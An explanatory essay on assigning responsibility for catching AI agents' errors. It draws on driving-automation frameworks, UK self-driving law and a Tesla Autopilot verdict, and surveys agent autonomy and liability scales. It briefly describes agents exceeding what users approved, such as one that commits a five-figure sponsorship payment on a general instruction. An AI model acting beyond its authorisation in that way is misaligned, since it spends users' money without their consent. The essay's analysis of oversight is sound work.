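# Defining the Human's Role in AI Agent Products by Responsibility Rather than Capability

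## What does it mean to define the human's role by responsibility?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking several steps itself, using tools such as a browser, files, email or payment accounts. A chatbot asked about an overdue bill will draft a reply, while an agent can find the bill in the inbox, log in to the supplier's website, pay, and email the supplier to confirm. The provider is the company that builds or sells the agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, such as an employer, a hospital or a shop, and the user is the person who gives it a task. In a very small firm, one person may be both deployer and user.

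Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the ways people evaluate agents and found no standard meaning of the word. They note that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic writes of models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions describe what the software does, and neither mentions a role for the customer. This omission may confuse users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people using agents were unsure of their own role, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

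Defining the human's role by responsibility means describing an agent product first by who must catch its errors, and only then by what the agent can do. No single text sets this out for AI agents. The nearest model comes from driving. *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2021) sorts vehicles by the driver's role and responsibility rather than by the technology. Other parts of the idea come from work on agent design and from legal and moral philosophy.

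### One agent, three arrangements

The owner of a small building firm might use an agent that reads each supplier's invoice as it arrives, matches it against the purchase order, and pays on the supplier's website with the firm's card. *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a similar product, whose agents extract data from invoices, match them against purchase orders and execute payouts. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Visa and two payment companies, BILL and Billtrust, began the first live pilot of agents paying approved invoices through supplier portals.

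Press accounts of that pilot differ in whether they describe the agents' capability or the buyer's responsibility. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) reports that the agents complete payments without human authentication. Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) reports that the buyer still controls invoice approval. Both can be true, but only Radar Digital's account would help a bookkeeper work out what she still has to do.

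Suppose the building firm receives 200 invoices a month and the agent gets two of them wrong. From here on, only the arrangement around the agent changes.

- **The owner approves each payment.** Before any money moves, the agent sends her an approval prompt, a message asking permission to act. That makes 200 prompts a month, and at a minute each they take more than three hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet works this way for shopping: the agent fills the cart and the cardholder confirms every purchase, as Apetrei (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, reported.
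- **The owner reviews a monthly summary.** The agent pays on its own. At the end of the month she receives a list of 200 payments and has to look for mistakes in it, by which time the money has gone.
- **The provider guarantees the payments.** The agent again pays on its own, but the provider has agreed to make good any wrong payment and asks for no checking in return. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a strict version, in which the provider puts down a deposit behind specific promises about what the agent will not do, and a verified breach triggers a payment out of the deposit.

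Capability means how well a system performs tasks, usually as measured by tests. The agent would score 198 out of 200 on these invoices in all three products, but the owner's work would differ. In one, the owner makes 200 decisions in advance; in another, the owner searches through old records; and in the third, the owner does little more than forward a supplier's complaint. A seller could truthfully advertise all three as "99 per cent accurate", and a buyer who read that would not know whether she was supposed to check anything.

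Autonomy is also a separate concept. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define it as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to operate without user involvement, and they argue that it is a design decision developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. The paper illustrates this by keeping the agent the same (one model, one set of tools, one research question about the economic impact of generative AI) and giving its user five different roles, from operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help, to observer. The invoice example follows the same method.

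Feng and colleagues' scale does not determine who must catch the errors, though. The agent has the same freedom with the monthly summary as with the guarantee, and the scale would class the owner as an observer, or close to it, in both cases. Yet she is supposed to find the two bad payments only with the summary. Spending limits leave a similar question open. The Payouts.com agents ask for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, but somebody still has to be given the job of noticing a wrong payment within those limits.

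Capability still matters because it determines how many errors there are to catch, and no sensible provider would guarantee an agent that got one invoice in five wrong. But an error rate is not much use to a buyer until she knows whether she is responsible for finding the errors.

### Who must check, who can check, and who pays

Everyday talk puts several things under the word "responsible". The duty to check is the obligation, set by contract, law, professional rule or product design, to find and stop an AI system's errors. Liability is the legal obligation to bear or compensate a loss after an error has caused harm. Neither is the same as being able to find the error. So there are three questions to ask about any agent product:

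1. Who has the duty to check?
2. Who is able to check?
3. Who bears the loss when an error gets through?

Often, no single party is the answer to all three questions. Suppose the firm uses the monthly summary, and a supplier who is waiting for $4,200 sends the same bill again under a new invoice number. The agent pays both. The summary shows two payments to a regular supplier, with different dates and invoice numbers, so neither looks odd. This is a silent error, meaning an error in work that looks complete and triggers no warning. The supplier goes out of business before anyone notices.

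The owner had a duty to review the summary because her contract with the provider required it. Such terms are not unusual. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) records that GitHub, the software-hosting company, makes individual users responsible under its terms for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before use.

The provider was the party best able to catch the mistake. Its records of the agent's work include both invoices, which cite the same delivery, and software can easily compare the two. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a related problem. When the provider keeps the logs, a customer with a claim may have to get her evidence from the company she is claiming against. The owner could perhaps have asked for all 200 invoices and opened them one by one, so who was "able" to catch the mistake depends partly on how much work it is fair to expect.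 Someone who has the records can also still miss a mistake. In the user studies behind *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants looking at a step-by-step display of an agent's work missed small errors that had a real impact.

The loss might fall on the card issuer instead. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a planned protection for cardholders against charges that result from an agent's error, including purchases that depart from what the cardholder approved. To qualify, American Express must have registered the agent and received the cardholder's authenticated instruction from it, and the cardholder must first try to return the purchase where possible. A claim may still fail if the instruction was too subjective to verify, such as a request for the "best" of something. It is unclear whether the protection would cover a double payment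 to a builder's supplier. If it did, the owner would have the duty, the provider would have the ability, and the card issuer would bear the loss.

The card issuer may find it hard to check a purchase itself. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a banking conference. The requirement that the agent pass on the cardholder's instruction seems meant to give the issuer that missing information.

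Guarantees need careful reading for the same reason. A guarantee shifts the loss to the provider, but it frees the owner from checking only if none of its conditions require her to check. If the provider refunds only the wrong payments she reports within thirty days, she still has to do the monthly review, though she has a better chance of getting her money back.

### Responsibility before the event and after it

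The duty to check and liability also apply at different times. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan et al., 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to separate four senses in which somebody can be responsible: causing an event, having a role with tasks or duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. Role-responsibility applies before anything goes wrong, so the owner has a job to do on the last day of the month even if the agent has made no mistakes, whereas liability arises only after a loss.

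"Accountability", the most common word in this debate, tends to blur the difference. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term across 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations. The paper reports a minimal consensus that accountability is retrospective and involves answering to someone with a legitimate claim. Asking who is accountable for an agent will therefore probably produce an answer about what happens afterwards, but a user who has just switched the agent on needs to know what to do now.

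The two are still connected. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical account of how people can supervise agents, adopts the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they were obliged to guard against beforehand. A driver, for example, must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during the operation. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a person who takes on the job of ensuring that an algorithm does not discriminate against women. If a later audit finds that it favours men, it is appropriate to blame that person. By the same reasoning, if reviewing the summary was the building firm owner's job, it is fair to ask her how she missed the double payment. That question would make little sense under an unconditional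 guarantee.

But failing to catch an error does not automatically make someone liable for it. Porter and colleagues stress that a legal duty is necessary but not sufficient for liability. A negligence claim, for instance, requires that someone owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. An owner who read the summary with reasonable care and saw nothing strange has not obviously breached any duty. Parties to a contract, with rare exceptions, owe contractual duties only to each other. If the double payment emptied the account and a different supplier went unpaid, that supplier could not normally rely on the owner's promise to the provider to check. A guarantor has to pay because it promised to, whether or not it had a duty to look for errors.

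Researchers disagree about whether the owner who could not have spotted the duplicate is responsible. Porter and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires control and knowledge, so she must have been able to foresee the consequences and, in practice, to act differently. Baum and colleagues require less. They argue that she owes an explanation even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier, when she set the agent's rules and reviewed its work. She is to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. The provider may also owe a full explanation, since in their view sharing responsibility does not reduce what each party is responsible for. Who should compensate whom is a further question.

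The disagreement matters more for what the job includes than for the money. Baum and colleagues would include setting the limits, reading the records, revising the rules and deciding not to deploy an agent that nobody can properly oversee. Porter and colleagues offer a test to apply before anything has gone wrong: a role should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Expecting someone to take over a self-driving vehicle instantaneously fails this test because it is not achievable. The monthly review fails for the same reason, at least for duplicates, if the summary leaves out the details needed to spot them, even if the contract makes the owner responsible for checking.

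### Why spending and sending raise the stakes

A person can usually check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted by the time the person checks its work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where users regain control only after consequential actions have begun or finished, and cases where they cannot undo the result. Requiring people to approve every action in advance is a poor general remedy. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour; if she has to approve each one, she loses most of the reason for delegating.

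JPMorgan Chase is already blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that its customers give them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A case in *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for agents' actions, illustrates the kind of trouble that can arise. A user gives an agent a general instruction to arrange networking at Davos, and the agent finds contacts, writes to them, negotiates, and agrees to a five-figure sponsorship payment. The paper's analysis of liability depends largely on whether the product's interface gave the user a real opportunity to check so large a commitment before the agent made it.

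## How did driving automation come to sort cars by what the driver must do?

Most public discussion of self-driving cars relies on a six-level scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale appears in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. J3016 defines each level by the roles of the human, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and its first listed purpose is to clarify the driver's role. People often read the levels as a ranking of how well a car drives, which is only partly right.

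The levels depend on who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it) and on who takes over when the system reaches its limits or fails.

- Level 0: the driver does everything, although the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed. The driver does the rest and supervises.
- Level 2: the car does both. The driver still watches the road, supervises, and takes over immediately when necessary.
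- Level 3: the car performs the whole driving task in limited conditions, such as stop-and-go motorway traffic. The human becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond when the car asks for help.
- Level 4: the car drives in limited conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without help. Anyone inside is a passenger.
- Level 5: the car does the same on any road, and in any conditions, that a typically skilled human could manage.

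The manufacturer sets a car's level through the car's design and the instructions to the user, so testing the car is not enough to determine its level. A driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. Two cars might follow the same motorway equally well, one at Level 2 and the other at Level 3, because only the Level 2 car's manufacturer expects somebody to watch the road. The SAE scale therefore has more to do with autonomy than with capability.

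The scale does not cover accountability. SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and J3016 does not settle who is to blame if a Level 3 user sleeps through a request to take over.

### Koopman's five modes

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote his 2021 guide for consumers and legislators, and was content for engineers to keep using the SAE levels. He complained that companies used "Level 3" to mean different things, and that the levels leave out safety tasks other than driving, such as making sure children wear seat belts. He therefore gave each of his five modes separate entries for driving, driving safety and other safety, and added a note on liability.

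| Mode | Who drives | Who answers for driving safety | Who answers for other safety | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Human | Human | Human | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Human | Human | The driver, except for dangers beyond a reasonable driver's capacity to intervene |
| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Human | Not the driver for driving errors; the driver for passengers, cargo and what happens after a crash |
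| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle | No human driver to blame |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Trained safety driver | The organisation running the test |

His examples of Supervised driving were Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise. A heavy truck is Automated if its driver can ignore the road on a motorway, and Autonomous if the driver may go to sleep. In road testing, the safety driver has to catch the errors, but the testing organisation is liable for them because it chose, trained and monitored the driver.

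Koopman put Level 3 under Supervised because he read J3016 as requiring a Level 3 driver to monitor the car and be ready to take over without notice. But under the text of J3016, the fallback-ready user need not supervise. His reading is better supported for mechanical breakdowns, because a Level 3 user must also respond to evident failures, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request from the car to take over.

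The exception for Supervised driving matters most for AI agents. If a car drifts towards the barrier for several seconds, an attentive driver could steer it back, so the driver is responsible for the crash. If the car swerves into the next lane in a fraction of a second, no driver could have stopped it, so the driver is not responsible. The driver therefore has to check only what a reasonable driver could check. A driver who slept through a slow drift would still be responsible, because a reasonable driver could have corrected it.

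Koopman also placed conditions on the manufacturer. A Supervised car must monitor the driver effectively, and a driver without special training must be able to keep it safe. He thought this limited the mode to motorway cruising. In his view, supervising a car that can turn at junctions is too demanding for an ordinary driver, and such a car is probably a test vehicle.

*Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2022) cut the list to four modes by dropping Automated, and changed the exception to a supervising driver's responsibility. The driver is now responsible "absent vehicle defects", and a car is defective if its automation does not perform as described to the driver. If a manufacturer tells drivers its car stops at red lights, and the car rolls through one slowly enough for an attentive driver to brake, the driver would be responsible under the 2021 rule, but the car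 would be defective under the 2022 rule. The later rule may be easier to apply to software, since anyone can read a product description, whereas finding out what a reasonable person could have caught takes experiments.

### Who stands behind the vehicle?

Koopman's table makes the vehicle responsible for safety in two of the modes, but a car cannot pay damages. Koopman worked on this problem with William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. Their paper, *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023), proposes a legal fiction called the "computer driver". If the car drove less carefully than a reasonable human driver would have, a court would hold the manufacturer liable for the negligence. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023), a summary of the joint work, argues that this approach suits everyday collisions better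 than product liability does and would change existing law less.

Fault is harder to assign when a human and a machine share the driving. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, propose a statute to settle when a human occupant is guilty of contributory negligence, meaning carelessness that contributed to the harm. They want to stop manufacturers from defeating deserving claims by pointing to the complicated mix of human and machine actions. Koopman's summary highlights two rules for supervised driving. One concerns the need for effective driver monitoring, and the other requires the human to intervene when they could reasonably be expected to know to do so. He warns that without such rules the driver may become a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a failure of a system they could barely control.

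The model statute in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) adds a grace period during part of the handover from car to human, when the human cannot be at fault as a matter of law. Widen and Koopman thus try to assign responsibility at each moment. Burke Robertson (2024) instead recommends that courts consider "collaborative driving as a system" when they allocate liability, and argues that the human should not bear all the liability.

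### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that needs someone to watch the road therefore does not qualify, however well it drives.

Some self-driving cars will still need a person on board who can take over. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), calls this person the "user-in-charge", meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not doing so, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. If the car speeds or runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge commits no offence.

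The immunity covers only the way the car drives. For other purposes the law treats the user-in-charge as the driver, so the immunity does not protect someone who is drunk or has no licence. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. Setting off in a car whose dangerous condition would have been obvious to a careful user is a separate offence. PACTS (2024), a British transport safety body, describes the user's remaining duties as keeping the car roadworthy, maintaining it and taking back control when notified. This role is close to Koopman's Automated mode.

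The Act regulates the handover in some detail. A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The government must set requirements designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over;
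- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another alert when the period ends;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The immunity ends with the period, so a user-in-charge who is still reading a newspaper can then be guilty of a driving offence. But the user keeps the immunity if the offence results from the car failing to cope safely without a response, as it is required to. The Act also protects the user if the car creates a dangerous situation before returning control, for example by entering a bend too fast. The user is not guilty of a resulting offence if they drove to the standard of a careful and competent driver after the handover.

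Koopman's stricter 2022 proposal would let a human choose to take control but never require it, so that safety never depends on a takeover. The Act adopts part of this by requiring the car to cope if nobody responds to a demand to take over, but a person who ignores the demand can still be prosecuted.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body with general responsibility for making sure the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator, an organisation with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. *Green light for self-driving cars* (2024), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that under a separate Act of 2018 insurers compensate injured road users first and then recover the money from others.

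British drivers cannot rely on the immunity yet. There can be no user-in-charge without an authorised vehicle, and the power to authorise vehicles is in Part 1, which the official text, up to date to 12 June 2026, still marks as wholly not in force. Rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services have applied since May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), but much of the rest awaits further regulations. Auto Express' *Driverless cars won’t get UK green light until 2027* (2025) quotes the Department for Transport as planning to implement the legislation in the second half of 2027.

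### A promise and a label

Mercedes-Benz voluntarily took on some of this responsibility for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 feature for slow motorway traffic. The company said publicly that it would accept responsibility if the system caused a crash while the driver was using it properly. This comes close to the guarantee in the invoice example, except that the driver must still respond to a request to take over.

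A manufacturer's promise to pay damages does not protect the driver from prosecution. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Widen and Koopman (2023) discuss a car that runs a red light and causes a fatal crash, and another that speeds by enough to constitute a felony without prompting the human to take over. They conclude that existing law does not deal adequately with such cases. The British immunity is one solution, but it requires legislation.

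Since 2024 Tesla has called its most advanced driver-assistance system "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The first part of the name describes a capability, and the word in brackets states the driver's duty. Putting "supervised" in a product's name does not show that its users can supervise it. Koopman also uses the word, but he thinks ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise a system that turns at junctions, as Tesla's does. In 2022 he accused Tesla of using the Level 2 category as a loophole to put immature technology on public roads with untrained owners as testers.

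Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that manufacturers have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, and drivers who misunderstand it may stop paying attention. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that buyers are suing Tesla over allegedly deceptive promises about its "self-driving" cars. Tesla is asking an appeals court to undo the class action, arguing that there is no proof that every buyer saw the statement at issue. In Britain, according to Simmons & Simmons, sellers may not use the term "self-driving" from 7 January 2027 to market a vehicle not officially classed as self-driving. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" would appear to break that rule, even with the qualifier in brackets.

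### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

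In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Tesla's share of those losses was $19.5 million and $23.1 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

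Koopman's exception would not have excused McGee, because a reasonable driver who was watching the road could have stopped at the stop sign. The case against Tesla had more to do with the conditions Koopman places on the manufacturer. The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a camera system to make sure the driver paid attention, a geographical limit on where Autopilot would work, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The jury could therefore find that Tesla had designed the driver's role badly even if it accepted that McGee had failed in that role.

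Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. The driver in that case had been drinking and was himself a plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first of these cases in which the victim was a third party. This may have weakened the defence that the driver was to blame, since Benavides Leon had never agreed to supervise Autopilot.

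The verdict is not final. Judge Beth Bloom refused to set it aside in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still open in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make cars stop for nonexistent threats, and that large verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features. The accelerator argument is the most serious objection to treating the case as a precedent for automation, because McGee was partly driving the car as well as supervising it. Even if the verdict survives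 the appeal, it will only show how one jury judged one design under Florida law.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

A car can change modes several times on one journey, and Koopman insists that the driver must always know which mode the car is in. The same applies to the user of an agent that asks permission before paying a bill but not before sending an email. A user who believes that every action needs approval will not check for emails the agent has sent without asking.

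The British rules on handovers also apply fairly well to agents. An approval prompt resembles a transition demand, and it too should be noticeable, leave enough time to respond, and have a safe outcome if nobody answers. Agents have an advantage because they can usually postpone an action, such as paying an invoice, until a human responds, whereas a car on a motorway must keep driving while it waits.

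Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Driving is one well-defined task, and courts have long judged whether people do it carefully. Widen and Koopman's computer driver depends on that shared standard of care. An agent might pay invoices, book travel and draft a contract, and each job would need its own standard.

Koopman could also assume that the person supervising a car holds a driving licence. A licence shows that someone once knew how to drive, though it does not prove that they can supervise automation. Nobody has to pass a test before letting an agent use their bank account, and people may well delegate a task because they do not know how to do it.

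Because motor insurance is compulsory, a crash victim can often be paid before the driver, the manufacturer and the insurers agree on who was at fault. Users of AI agents have no general equivalent. If an agent makes a wrong payment, whether anyone reimburses the user depends on the contract, the card issuer's rules or a lawsuit.

The most awkward difference is that car crashes are immediately visible, so investigators can start from a known time and place. The builder whose agent paid the same bill twice had no such signal. Koopman's exception, in its 2021 form, assumes a danger that an attentive person would see, and depends on whether they could have reacted in time. A user may have all month to react to a silent error and still never see it. A version for agents would have to excuse the user from responsibility for errors that a reasonable person could not have found in what the agent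 showed them, however long they looked.

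## How would AI agent products be sorted by who must catch errors?

Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978 for remotely operated undersea equipment, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces later scales back to it. Lassiter and Bent sort recent scales for AI agents by whether they measure how much of the work the agent can do, the agent's role, or the user's role. None of these scales measures who must catch the agent's errors, though some come close to describing it.

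### Capability, control and the user's role

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by comparing them with people. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate autonomy scale runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. In this framework, greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy, but people don't have to use it. For example, driving examiners might still want candidates to use a car with no automation after fully self-driving cars are widely available.

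In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort systems by who controls the program. At the lowest level, the software displays the model's answer. At the next, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written. Higher up, it chooses which tool to use, and above that, whether to continue to another step. In such a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. At the top level, the model writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that nobody should build systems at the top level.

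The building firm's invoice agent is a multi-step agent whether its owner approves each payment, reviews a monthly summary or has a guarantee, because the program is the same. A person can also give up control of a program and still be responsible for checking what it did.

Feng and colleagues propose a scale that is closer to the owner's concerns because it defines each level by the user's job. An operator does the planning. A collaborator shares the planning with the agent and can take over its work at any point. A consultant gives advice and preferences to an agent that does most of the work, and may have no direct way to take over. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

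An approver's task is clear enough, but the role doesn't establish whether she is responsible for what she approves. Suppose the owner approves a $4,200 payment that turns out to be a duplicate. Her click might mean that she had checked the invoice against her records, or only that she had given the agent permission to go ahead. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at this level. Their question is about whether approval works, and it leaves open what the approver is responsible for.

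In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman discusses the remote staff who help robotaxis. He distinguishes a supervisor, who must notice problems and step in even if the vehicle does not request help, from a decider, who answers the vehicle's questions, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. He argues that a remote assistant who answers a question must take due care over that decision, but only that decision, because the answer changes what the vehicle does. The robotaxi industry holds that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety. By Koopman's reasoning, the building firm's owner would be responsible for careless approvals, but not for a problem the agent should have raised and did not. His argument is about what ought to happen, and a contract could assign responsibility differently.

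The autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose leaves a similar gap. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives it increasing help until it passes. The least help it needs determines its autonomy level. With the pass mark at 99 per cent, the invoice agent would pass alone and earn the highest rating, even though somebody would still have to find its two wrong payments a month.

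### Permission and liability

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure for approving agents at ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5. The rating limits how much autonomy the agent can be allowed, on a scale from A1 to A5, and the reviewers choose a level within that limit at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application. Companies already treat employees this way, since someone able to do a job alone may still need a manager's signature.

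Each permission level has a note on accountability. At A3 the agent acts under supervision, and its actions must be approved by a human, reversible, or otherwise safeguarded. At A4 people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps, so failures are more likely to come from bad design. At A5 the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. This scale comes closest to classifying by responsibility, but it is a procedure for use inside one company and does not divide duties between that company and its providers.

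Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief produced with Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, ties liability to autonomy. It borrows a principle from the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, that people should not be liable for what they cannot control. As an agent makes more decisions on its own, liability would move from the user to the developers, who are better placed to prevent harm.

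The brief is inconsistent about when responsibility starts to shift away from users. In the summary, the shift starts at levels 3 and 4 out of five, but in the main text users are in charge up to level 3 and liability shifts away from them at levels 4 and 5. The building firm's owner would want to know which version applies because, according to the brief, agents that need approval for financial transactions might be at level 3 or 4.

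All this concerns how courts and legislators should treat agents. The user of a highly autonomous product sold today may still be liable. A provider can sell an agent that runs for a month without asking the user anything, under a contract that makes the user review every action and bear every loss. A provider could also guarantee the work of a simple spelling checker.

Interface recognises that if less control always meant less liability, as its principle suggests, a user could avoid liability by choosing the most autonomous agent on the market and ignoring it. The owner of the building firm could do so by switching off the approval prompts. Interface would therefore have users keep a duty to choose and deploy agents carefully. This duty is especially important because no authority has to approve agents before release, whereas the British Act requires such approval for self-driving cars.

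The following table shows roughly where the invoice agent falls on each scale, by that scale's definitions. The fourth row uses an OECD scale, as summarised by Lassiter and Bent. It runs from systems that only recommend, to those that need approval, to those that act unless someone stops them, to those that act with no human involvement.

| What the scale measures | Owner approves each payment | Owner reviews a monthly summary | Provider guarantees the payments |
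|---|---|---|---|
| Performance compared with people | Same level | Same level | Same level |
| Control of the program | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| The user's role | Approver | Observer | Observer |
| Human involvement in actions | Human in the loop | Human out of the loop | Human out of the loop |
| Permission inside a company | A3 | A4 | A4 |

No row separates the monthly summary from the guarantee. The permission scale might, but only if the reviewers counted a refund as a safeguard. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. These scales mostly measure authority, and a provider can transfer the authority to act without transferring responsibility.

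### Five categories by duty to check

No published classification seems to sort agents by who has the duty to check for errors. The five categories below adapt Koopman's driving modes and add elements from the British rules and the proposals above. Koopman might not accept this adaptation. His modes mostly divide the work between a human and a vehicle, but with agents the human side needs dividing further, because the person typing the request may be a consumer, a lawyer or an employee following orders.

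Placing a product in a category requires evidence of who must catch its errors, which can come from a law, a professional rule, a contract, or the product's own controls and instructions. Test scores and advertisements are not enough. A binding rule should count for more than advice on a screen. If none of these sources makes anyone responsible for catching errors, the product has no category, and a buyer should know that before using it.

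Unclear responsibility may be fairly common among AI agent products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Most were built by one company on another company's model, and a third party might then deploy them. The Index's *Further Details* page concludes that no single entity in this chain is clearly responsible.

**The user does the work and checks suggestions.** A product belongs here if it acts only when the user calls on it and its output takes effect only when the user adopts it. Microsoft Copilot, which Feng and colleagues list among their operator-level products, would usually qualify when it suggests text or code. The user has to read each suggestion before relying on it, much as a driver stays in charge of a car that gives lane warnings. The provider would have to present suggestions clearly as suggestions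 and ensure that the product does not act uninvited.

In 114 of the 152 lower-autonomy incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examines, the error was in finished output that looked the same as correct output, so it would be a mistake to treat this category as the safe one.

**The agent acts and the user must catch its errors.** Evidence that a product belongs in this category might be an approval prompt, a contract term requiring review, or an instruction to monitor the agent. The user's task depends on which of Koopman's two roles the product creates. A decider must consider each request properly, while a supervisor must look for problems without being asked.

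Koopman's conditions for supervised cars suggest that the provider would owe the user an agent that an ordinary person can supervise, with records that reveal errors, enough time to react, and a way to stop it. Interface adds safeguards for when human oversight is likely to fail. Some products did not meet even the basic conditions at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a usage limit. Koopman's limit on a supervising driver's duty would also apply to the user.

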